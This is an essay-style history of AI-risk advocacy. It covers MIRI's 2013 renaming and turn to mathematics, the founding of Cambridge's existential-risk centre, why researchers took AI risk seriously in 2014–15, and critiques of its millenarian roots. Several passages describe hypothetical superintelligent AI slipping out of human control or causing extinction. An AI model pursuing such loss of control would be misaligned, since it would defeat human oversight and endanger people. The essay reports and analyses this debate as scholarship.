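MIRI changed its work as well as its name. That spring, it announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). It explained that academics had been hard to interest in its earlier strategy papers because the papers were speculative, crossed several disciplines and relied on assumptions that other researchers might not share. A mathematician can quickly understand a clearly stated problem and may enjoy working on it without believing that it matters to human survival.

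MIRI's main example was the "Löbian obstacle". An AI that rewrites itself should first check that the new version is safe, ideally by proving it. If the new version will also act on what it can prove, the old one must establish that whatever the new one proves is true. Löb's theorem makes this difficult, because a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The old version therefore cannot give general approval to a successor that uses the same rules of proof.

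In November 2012 four people spent a week at the institute working on problems of this kind. Alfred Tarski had proved a related limit, that such a system cannot define truth for its own sentences. The four found a way around it by giving sentences probabilities instead of calling them true or false. According to MIRI, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had answered Kruel's questions about AI risk, commented within hours of seeing a draft online.

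Gowers's interest showed that MIRI could get mathematicians to look at its work even if they didn't agree with it about the danger. But the theorems matter most if a future AI reasons by formal proof, and Karnofsky had already objected that the institute was planning for too specific a machine. Developers later built trained neural networks, which do not choose their actions that way, so the work has been of little practical use to those developers so far.

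By MIRI's count, its website's average number of monthly visitors rose from 14,843 at singularity.org to 28,613 at the new address in 2013. The comparison is rough because the old address had been in use for only eight months, but the readers who had feared losing a valuable brand were too pessimistic, at least about the website. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI, they most often named Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, followed by his essays on reasoning, neither of which depends on the word "singularity".

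MIRI also did not break with futurists completely. Its staff reviewed *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's 2013 book about the dangers of AI, for two futurist websites. Muehlhauser's review appeared on Kurzweil's site and led to at least 20 sales. His deputy's review for Singularity Hub, Singularity University's site, led to at least 60. MIRI held a launch party for the book and invited several major journalists, but the party led to no major press stories.

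MIRI increasingly left the public argument to others. In 2013 it wrote that the Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge had an "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most outreach to those two, a group at MIT, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and writers such as Barrat.

### The Cambridge centre

The Cambridge centre grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), the philosopher Huw Price recalled sharing the taxi with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer and donor to the Singularity Institute. Tallinn told him he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. Price had heard of the singularity, but had never met anyone "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business" who considered it so pressing.

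Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew the cosmologist Martin Rees. Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, had warned in *Our Final Century* (2003) that new technologies might cause a catastrophe, though he worried mostly about biotechnology. Price introduced him to Tallinn, and in 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

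Price and Rees intended from the start for their Cambridge centre to improve the subject's reputation. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees that people regarded some of the topics as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important, since a serious risk might go unexamined because of its bad name. They decided that the centre could act as a "reputational counterweight", using the standing of Cambridge and of the centre's supporters to make neglected subjects more respectable.

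Price's case for worrying about AI resembles the Singularity Institute's. In the University of Cambridge announcement, he said that gorillas are dying out because people arrange the environment to suit themselves, not because people are hostile to gorillas. In his essay, he argued that people control their surroundings through intelligence, even though accidents of biology limit it, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal. A machine without those limits might control its surroundings better than people do. Price had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi, but he saw no good reason for confidence either.

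Price later called the problem he wanted to solve a "reputation trap". Scientists avoid a discredited subject because anyone who looks at it with an open mind becomes discredited too, so the evidence goes unread. His main example was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can produce useful energy near room temperature. In 2015 he thought that fraud or a large error was looking increasingly unlikely as an explanation for the results of Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who was trying to sell a cold-fusion reactor, but physicists in general have never accepted Rossi's claims. This makes the example awkward, because a centre that lends respectability to neglected subjects will sometimes choose one that scientists were right to neglect.

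Price and his colleagues acknowledged this risk. They wrote in a grant application that far more fringe ideas have failed than have been vindicated. They argued that investigating a warning is still worthwhile when wrongly dismissing it could be catastrophic. This argument justifies examining the evidence, which was all the centre proposed to do.

### "Terminator studies"

The university announced the centre on 25 November 2012, and newspapers illustrated the story with pictures of killer robots. A reader of the LessWrong discussion *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) checked 16 of the reports. Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films, and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist had no such picture and no reference to HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger.

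The BBC's headline, *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, was typical. ITPro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* promised "ways to see off Terminator-style threat", and Higher Ed Dive repeated a newspaper's description of the new field as "Terminator studies". The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) added "believe it or not". A few headlines were more restrained, such as the Independent's *Will machines kill mankind?* (Legge, 2012).

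The centre's founders had sought the attention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, told LessWrong that the centre had run a deliberate "media splash" campaign while it still had no employees and was looking for money. It had also published nothing, so the coverage was a response to its founders and its university. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues thought it was good that the term "existential risk" was reaching the public at all.

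The reports did improve in one respect on the singularity articles of 2008 to 2011. Readers could find the central claim, that indifference is enough to make a machine dangerous, in a short news item. Under its headline about an uprising, the BBC quoted Price's warning about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". Inquirer Technology's *Cambridge to study technology’s risk to humans* (2012) printed the same remark and his comparison with animals that people have endangered by using up what the animals need. Neither report mentioned Kurzweil, immortality or the Rapture.

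Journalists mentioned the *Terminator* even when the speakers were a Cambridge philosopher and the Astronomer Royal. That comparison evidently came from the idea of dangerous machines and would have appeared whatever label the founders used. The comparisons with eternal life had more to do with Kurzweil, and they disappeared from these reports when his name did. The founders avoided his name and used Cambridge's at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

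Ó hÉigeartaigh later became the centre's director. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he said the films bothered him because a film needs a protagonist and a story, so people who plan around one prepare for a small and unrealistic set of dangers.

The comparison with religion also returned. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, complained about a Washington Post article that traced AI risk to the "fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who thought such claims were closer to religion than research. A Nature editorial had dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about extinction a week earlier. Price replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and that Russell, one of the scientists giving the warning, was nowhere near the fringe. By then, both Price's centre and MIRI had operated for a decade under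 names that did not include the word "singularity".

### Did the new name hide anything?

The critic who had once mistaken Yudkowsky for a software developer made the most serious charge against the renaming. He called the institute a crackpot organisation and accused its supporters of helping it to remove the "tell tale signs" that let outsiders easily recognise such organisations. He argued that an honest organisation changes its goals first and then looks for a name that describes them, whereas the institute was studying why people rejected it and looking for words that would stop them. He thought "Center for AI Safety" would amount to a lie, because the institute did nothing about the safety of, for example, self-driving cars.

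Other readers asked a moderator to deal with the critic, but one admitted that he had a point, since an organisation looks suspicious when it switches to a more euphemistic name. Another answered that the word "singularity" had become inseparable from Kurzweil, whose ideas were quite different from the institute's, and that a more accurate name would help people understand the institute. The critic replied that the institute believed in a particularly extreme singularity, in which an AI in a basement becomes vastly superhuman within weeks, and that the old name was, if anything, too broad.

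The institute's old name was accurate in Good's sense of "singularity" but misled readers who understood the word in Kurzweil's sense. It worked badly as a warning in Muehlhauser's story because it led an expert to refute a theory the institute did not hold.

But MIRI chose a name that could belong to almost any AI laboratory, as *The Singularity Wars* concedes, rather than a more accurate one that would correct the misunderstanding. A stranger who hears only the name therefore learns less than before. The charge of concealment fails mainly because MIRI kept stating its views elsewhere. Its renaming statement described its mission as ensuring that "smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", and in 2013 it published an ebook called *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. MIRI also partly met the critic's own test, since it had already handed over the Summit and the rationality training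 when it took the new name, and it then turned to technical research.

### The words come back

Bostrom, too, avoided "singularity" in his 2014 book, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought the word back in a June 2025 essay called "The Gentle Singularity". Altman wrote that humanity was already past the "event horizon", described AI's help with AI research as an early form of self-improvement, and compared progress to a smooth exponential curve. He was combining three ideas of the singularity, from Vinge, Good and Kurzweil respectively, that Yudkowsky had tried to separate in 2007. Altman also shared the hopefulness of earlier futurists, promising abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s, though he put solving the alignment problem ahead of spreading the benefits.

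The American government has since adopted another of the movement's terms. On 29 September 2026, an executive order required federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. That November, the law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. Federal agencies therefore now use the term for every kind of AI, including programs far less capable than a person.

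## Why did AI risk gain standing in 2014 and 2015?

In 2009, most members of the AAAI panel saw the fear of superintelligent machines as a popular worry that they might need to calm. By the end of 2015, nearly 7,000 people, including many of the field's leaders, had signed a letter calling for research to make AI beneficial, and almost 300 applicants had competed for grants to do such research. MIRI's name change in 2013 almost certainly didn't cause this shift, because few of these people had any connection with MIRI.

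Four other causes are plausible. Advocates may have presented the argument better, or more credible people may have taken it up. AI may have improved so visibly that the danger seemed less remote. New institutions with new funding may have made the subject worth researchers' time. Each cause would have persuaded different people at different times.

| Possible cause | Who should have changed their minds first | When |
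|---|---|---|
| Better presentation | Readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, including people who had rejected the same argument from Yudkowsky | From summer 2014 |
| More credible messengers | Journalists and the public; AI researchers only if they respected the messenger's knowledge of AI | From spring 2014 |
| Visible progress | AI researchers, whether or not they had read Bostrom | Gradually after 2010 |
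| Money and institutions | Academics looking for grants | From January 2015 |

### From a newspaper article to a grant programme

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper the Independent published a warning by three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) began with a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine and told readers not to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They pointed to self-driving cars, a computer that had won *Jeopardy!*, and digital assistants such as Siri. They explained Good's intelligence explosion in one sentence and used Vinge's word "singularity" for it. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly reply that they would leave the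 lights on, yet people were preparing for AI in roughly that way. They found little serious research on the subject outside four non-profits, including MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped to found.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. According to Khatchadourian, he had planned a book on existential risks of every kind, but the chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into a separate file. Early in the book, Bostrom (2014) explained that he would avoid the word "singularity" because people had used it in many different senses and it had acquired an "aura of techno-utopian connotations" that had little to do with his argument. He kept only the idea of an intelligence explosion. He described how the world economy had moved from doubling every 909 years under farming to every 6.3 years under industry, and calculated that another jump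 of that size would make it double about every two weeks. But he told readers not to put much weight on the pattern, because the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously did not depend on fitting curves.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a New York Times best-seller. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended it.

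Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel, among the scientific organisers, together with Russell, Norvig and DeepMind's three founders. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised that nobody would share a participant's statements without permission. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fistfights. Most of the programme dealt with law, economics and how soon human-level AI might arrive. One session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and a panel that included Vinge and Yudkowsky.

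The Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then, according to the Cambridge centre CSER's announcement, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The signatories include Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time AAAI's magazine printed it that winter.

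The signatories committed themselves to very little. Their main demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and they did not mention extinction, superintelligence or the singularity. Part of the letter comes almost word for word from the Independent article. Both state that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and that nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it. In the article, Hawking and colleagues went on to warn that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history, whereas the letter only recommends avoiding "potential pitfalls". At least one researcher who thought Bostrom was badly wrong signed it.

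On 15 January Musk announced that he was giving the institute $10 million for research of the kind the letter recommended.

### The same argument in a better book

Goertzel knew the older version of the argument well, since he had worked at the Singularity Institute and later argued against it. His long review of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), has a section headed "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". He found that nearly all of the book's core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at the same time.

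The book supports him. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage identifies the two theses behind Bostrom's warning as the "orthogonality thesis" and the "instrumental convergence thesis". They are the Singularity Institute's 2010 premises about goals and resources under new names. Brundage illustrates the first with an agent as clever as Einstein whose only final goal is to count blades of grass.

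Brundage nevertheless thought the book much clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it, and Bostrom did sharpen the argument in places. For example, he wrote the speed of an intelligence explosion as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. Suppose a machine does the work itself, so that its optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and the machine improves at a steady pace. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, improvement slows down. The fraction doesn't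 establish which case is real, just as Good's argument didn't determine *k*, but critics can use it to say exactly what they doubt.

Several critics challenged the intelligence explosion itself, which few objections from 2008 to 2012 had addressed. Bengio suspected that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, rises steeply. He thought AI might hit the same wall of growing complexity that human intelligence faces, and noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, questioned whether more effort speeds up progress, because she found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. Hanson repeated that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it.

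Other advocates were also separating their case from Kurzweil's. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) denied that AI generally improves exponentially and predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It argued for starting work on the risk early because, like work on climate change, it would take decades.

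Some readers responded to the book's presentation. Its reception was one of the main reasons Karnofsky changed his mind. Peter (2016), a blogger who had donated to MIRI, wrote in *The AI Safety Landscape* that the book had done little for people who already followed the subject but had made many others willing to express concern. He thought this was because it looked academic and neutral enough to cite.

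Chalmers's 2010 paper is a difficulty for this explanation. As Goertzel points out, Chalmers had done for the singularity what Bostrom did for the danger in 2014, turning ideas that others had put forward informally into careful analytic philosophy. AI researchers did not start signing letters afterwards. The comparison is inexact, since Chalmers wrote for a journal of consciousness studies, kept "singularity" in his title and said much less about danger. But a rigorous argument by a well-known philosopher was evidently not enough in 2010. Bostrom's book also cannot explain earlier events, including the Independent article and the well-attended discussion that Russell had organised in Beijing in 2013.

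### Who was giving the warning?

Goertzel's review is also evidence that the reception depended on who made the argument. If Yudkowsky had made the same points for years and people listened only when Bostrom made them, something other than the content was responsible. Yudkowsky had never been to college and, in Goertzel's unkind summary, wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to belong to an exclusive club of the very clever. Bostrom was an Oxford professor who wrote for "the sober, buttoned-down grown-up world". But the two differed in both academic position and writing style, so the review can't show which difference made people listen.

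Bostrom wrote his first paper on the dangers of superintelligence in the 1990s, mostly for other transhumanists, and he had led an institute at Oxford since 2005. His credentials were the same in 2013, when few AI researchers paid attention to him, as in 2014, when many did, so credentials alone probably don't explain the change. He had not given up transhumanism either. In 2015 Khatchadourian noticed that he wore an ankle band with instructions for Alcor, which would freeze his body after his death.

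In 2014 and 2015, people like Hawking, Musk and Gates began warning about AI and made the danger front-page news. Hawking and colleagues did so even while referring to a film, using the word "singularity" and mentioning MIRI favourably. Their reputations evidently outweighed the associations that had embarrassed Muehlhauser in 2012.

Their fame impressed AI researchers much less, and it annoyed some of them. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that none of the three had worked substantially on AI, and aimed to report what people in the field thought. The 2009 panellists had made much the same complaint about warnings from outside the field. Russell was an exception, because he had co-written the field's main textbook. But he had already raised the possible end of the human race in that textbook in 2009, and his colleagues had taken little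 notice.

The warnings were also less independent than they looked, so treating each as separate evidence would have meant counting some of the evidence more than once. According to the University of Cambridge (2014), Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Price and Rees had set up partly to lend respectability to neglected dangers. Scientific American described Gates, Hawking and Musk as responding to an initiative of Tegmark's. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk in turn remarks that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and says "I agree with them", although he had issued his own warning months before they signed anything.

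### Machines that could see

Selman's main reason for the field's change of mood since 2009 was that machine perception had begun to work. In his Puerto Rico slides, he explained that researchers had spent more than fifty years developing methods for reasoning, searching and planning, all of which assumed that something else would tell the machine what was around it. Nothing could do this reliably. Even Stanley, the driverless car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once machines began to see and hear, many of the older methods became more useful because researchers could connect them to the real world.

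The advance also surprised them. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had given up on them. The networks had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took their success as support for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", which holds that progress towards AI depends mainly on computing power. Futurists had been saying something similar for years, while most AI researchers thought it naive. Selman even proposed "Friendly AI by design" as a research direction, crediting Russell, although the term "Friendly AI" came from Yudkowsky.

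Khatchadourian gives examples of surprising progress. On a common test of image recognition, Google's network had an error rate of 4.8 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for people. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said it would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years, before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Tom Mitchell, a member of the 2009 panel, no longer saw "gaping holes" in what researchers knew.

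The best evidence that progress in AI gave the argument standing comes from Selman, Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich, who sat on the sceptical panel in 2009 and went to Puerto Rico in 2015. They heard much the same argument both times, and it was still associated with futurism in 2015, since Vinge and Yudkowsky were also in Puerto Rico. The largest change between the two meetings was in the researchers' own field. The institute gave the same reason when Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, wrote that rapid progress made the research timely. Goertzel noticed the effect too. People used to call him nuts when he told them he was building AGI, but by 2015 they were as likely to ask whether Google hadn't already done it.

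Scientists may prefer to say that results changed their minds because it sounds better than saying they followed Hawking or a best-seller. The signatories wrote of a broad consensus that AI was "progressing steadily" and did not describe the progress as dramatic. The 2009 panel had also described progress as steady when it explained why there was no cause for alarm.

Progress alone also cannot have persuaded anyone that machines would have the wrong goals. If it could, the people who made deep learning work should have been the most worried, but in 2015 they generally were not. Hinton told Bostrom at a meeting in London that he expected AI no sooner than 2070 and feared its use by governments. But when Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton answered that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. For someone like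 Hinton, who accepted the reasoning about control but thought there was plenty of time, faster progress removes the main reason not to worry.

Some researchers may have been concerned for years without saying so publicly. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed the most cited AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, those who replied gave an average chance of 8 per cent to an existential catastrophe if human-level machines arrived. Nobody had asked the same people this question in 2009, so it is impossible to tell how far their beliefs changed and how far they became more willing to discuss them.

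### What the money bought

Musk's $10 million came too late to explain the change. The first signatories signed the letter at least four days before he announced the donation, and Selman was describing a shift that had already happened. Musk did attend the conference, so some signatories may have hoped for his support, but that can't explain a change of mood over five years.

Smaller sums had an effect earlier. Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge centre and helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference, where AI researchers, lawyers, economists and people worried about superintelligence met in private. Tegmark said these groups did not usually meet, and he thought they were ready to listen to one another by the time Bostrom's session began.

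Musk's money made research on AI risk a possible career. In early 2015 the institute invited research proposals, which Open Philanthropy described as the field's first formal call for proposals. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. Dario Amodei, who had taken part in Karnofsky's 2011 conversation with Tallinn, helped review the first round. There were more good proposals than the planned $6 million could cover, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and the institute chose 37 projects. They included work on how machines could learn people's preferences by watching them, a study of AI's economic effects, and one project at MIRI. Oxford and Cambridge shared £1 million for a joint programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

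Applying for a grant is weak evidence of belief, because academics often seek money for work they would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some projects would have found other funding. It also reported that several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because the sums were small for the work involved, and that deep learning was under-represented among the winners. The money therefore reached fewer of the people building the most powerful systems than the number of winners suggests.

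MIRI had promoted the subject of AI risk for longer than any other organisation, but its own standing rose much less than the subject's. Peter wrote at the end of 2016 that MIRI had received a large grant from Open Philanthropy, which it probably could not have got while mainstream researchers thought its concerns far-fetched, but that donations from its usual supporters had stagnated. He guessed that these supporters had given more readily when they saw themselves as a tribe opposed to AI's promoters.

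Progress in AI seems to be the best explanation for why researchers changed their minds, since it reached them around the time their views shifted. They changed their minds quickly because a readable statement of the argument for AI risk was already available, and because Tegmark and Tallinn had brought researchers together to discuss it. Hawking and Musk had more influence on newspaper coverage than on the field.

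### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Few people had seen more of the progress that impressed Selman. Splinter interviewed him for *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub (2015) listed under the same title on 27 February. Ng said he did not work on the danger of evil AI, just as he did not work on "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said evil AI might be a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. He worried much more about jobs. A year later, Fortune (2016) reported, he told a San Francisco audience that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

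Ng was partly right that it was too early to work on the problem productively. Work that starts before anyone knows what the machines will be like can easily turn out not to apply to them, as MIRI's theorems about formal proof show. But he was responding to a fear that software would become conscious and turn evil, and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on either. Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars also assumes that the problem would grow slowly and visibly enough to leave people time to act, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about.

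Ng was wrong about the timing. He cited translation as an example of what AI still lacked, because machines had processed far more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. Machines now translate fluently, and within eleven years controlling advanced AI was a practical concern at the companies building it.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had signed the open letter but thought Bostrom's picture was wrong because it equated intelligence with autonomy. He also disputed that experts shared Bostrom's concern. In March 2016 AAAI sent a questionnaire on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers whom it honours for sustained contributions. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when the fellows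 thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, answered.

| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of the 80 fellows |
|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Within 10 years | None |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He therefore counted 92.5 per cent of the fellows as not seeing superintelligence as a threat, and published the result that September under a headline to that effect.

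In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked the experts about a threat. They pointed out that Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and that Bostrom expected later dates than the experts he had surveyed himself, so Etzioni had in effect classified both men as unworried. They wrote that he could have used the same figures to announce that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also noted that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

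This refutes Etzioni's conclusion but not his data, which do show that hardly any of the fellows expected superintelligence soon. Dafoe and Russell also overstated their case a little. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey as showing that over half of the most cited authors who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome, but that figure combines "extremely bad" with "on balance bad", and only 29 of the 100 authors had replied. In November, Etzioni responded that he and Dafoe and Russell differed on many details, and apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

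### What researchers think now

Grace later led larger surveys, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* dates to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 2,778 AI researchers responded. Grace and her colleagues asked part of the sample one version of the question about human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2. The mean was higher because a worried minority gave much higher numbers than the rest. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a survey from December 2024 in which the median was 10 per cent and a quarter of researchers answered 25 per cent or more.

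Dietterich, who was in Puerto Rico and signed the letter, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk, and that asking about extinction promotes the idea. Only one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited replied, and people who find the subject silly may well have been less inclined to. The results are therefore better evidence that serious concern is common among AI researchers than of exactly how common it is.

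Opinion on AI risk remains divided. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a Swedish newspaper's poll that asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at between 60 and 80 per cent, while others thought the evidence for any such catastrophe was very weak. But more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey, described in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026), favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

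By then some of the strongest warnings were coming from inside the AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and had just left Anthropic, accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives and suggested temporary limits on how capable AI may become. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered the risk from existing models low. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

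Their employers partly agreed. According to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down. Amodei, who had helped review the grant applications in 2015 and now ran Anthropic, publicly asked for slower development and for outsiders to evaluate the companies' models.

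## Do futurist origins count against the arguments?

By 2015 leading AI researchers were discussing the danger in public, but some scholars think the idea's futurist origins are a reason to doubt it. They see belief in superintelligent machines, hopeful or fearful, as the latest form of an old religious or ideological tradition. The argument for discounting the belief is roughly that people have expected the end of the world for thousands of years and find the expectation satisfying with or without evidence. Belief in a coming superintelligence has the same structure, on this view, and many of the people who hold it also hope to live forever, so they would probably believe it even if it were false. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing from their belief, and should suspect that they found their arguments after they were already convinced.

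Journalists who joked about the "rapture of the geeks" had no such argument in mind. This one has steps that a reader can check.

### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, worked out the comparison in detail in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He used the name "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science books that promise immortality through mind uploading. His main examples were two books by Kurzweil and two by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which he compared with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God will soon defeat evil and set up a perfect kingdom, where they will live forever in glorified bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, people suffer because their brains are slow and forgetful and their bodies die. Technology will soon free them to live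 on as software among transcendently intelligent machines, and the dead will return as simulations.

Geraci also argued that this vision comes from a particular religious inheritance. In Japan, where Shinto tradition holds that objects as well as people have spiritual power, priests performed rituals for some of the first factory robots. Geraci connected this tradition with the way the Japanese welcome robots into public life, and concluded that people can combine religion and robotics without expecting an apocalypse. The abstract of a later talk, in CenSAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse*, reports that ideas like Moravec's were practically absent from India in the late twentieth century.

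Geraci had weaker evidence that Apocalyptic AI was influential. In his survey, 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books, but that doesn't show they believed what they read. When he visited the robotics institute where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Apocalyptic AI's claims. He even counted the *IEEE Spectrum* special report as a sign of the movement's growing importance, although most of its contributors were sceptical.

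The philosopher Diane Proudfoot made a similar comparison in "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", a chapter in the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*. She drew on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the fear of death by adopting beliefs that promise some kind of survival. She also examined whether an uploaded mind would be the same person as the original. If a computer can store one backup of somebody, it can store two, and they cannot both be the original. Neither has a better claim, so a single backup may be only a copy too. Francis Heylighen, who replied in the same book, agreed that religion had inspired the belief but thought such distinctions were nitpicking that scientists could ignore.

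Neither Geraci nor Proudfoot concluded that the forecasts were false. Geraci thought the religious themes deserved public debate "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". Proudfoot noted that a psychological explanation does not refute the singularity any more than it refutes religion.

### A messianic institute?

James Hughes, a sociologist who had helped run the World Transhumanist Association, applied the comparison to the Singularity Institute itself. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) defined millennialism as the expectation that the existing world will be destroyed and a perfect one will replace it. He found it in Christianity, in China and India, and in secular movements such as revolutionary socialism and fascism. He thought it distorted people's judgement of catastrophic risks, and he classed the institute as "messianic".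 In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) called the institute's semi-monastic effort to build a machine that would protect humanity from the Terminator "a form of magical thinking".

Hughes's 2008 essay appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited, so this criticism was available inside the movement from early on. Hughes hoped that people in the movement who knew about these biases could separate well-grounded risk assessments from what he called "psycho-cultural baggage". He also wrote that millennial thinking can lead people to underestimate a risk as well as overestimate it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a recent study that supports his general idea. In the study, people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent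 or ignore threats such as climate change and AI. But because this bias can push estimates either way, we cannot infer from it whether the institute's estimate was too high.

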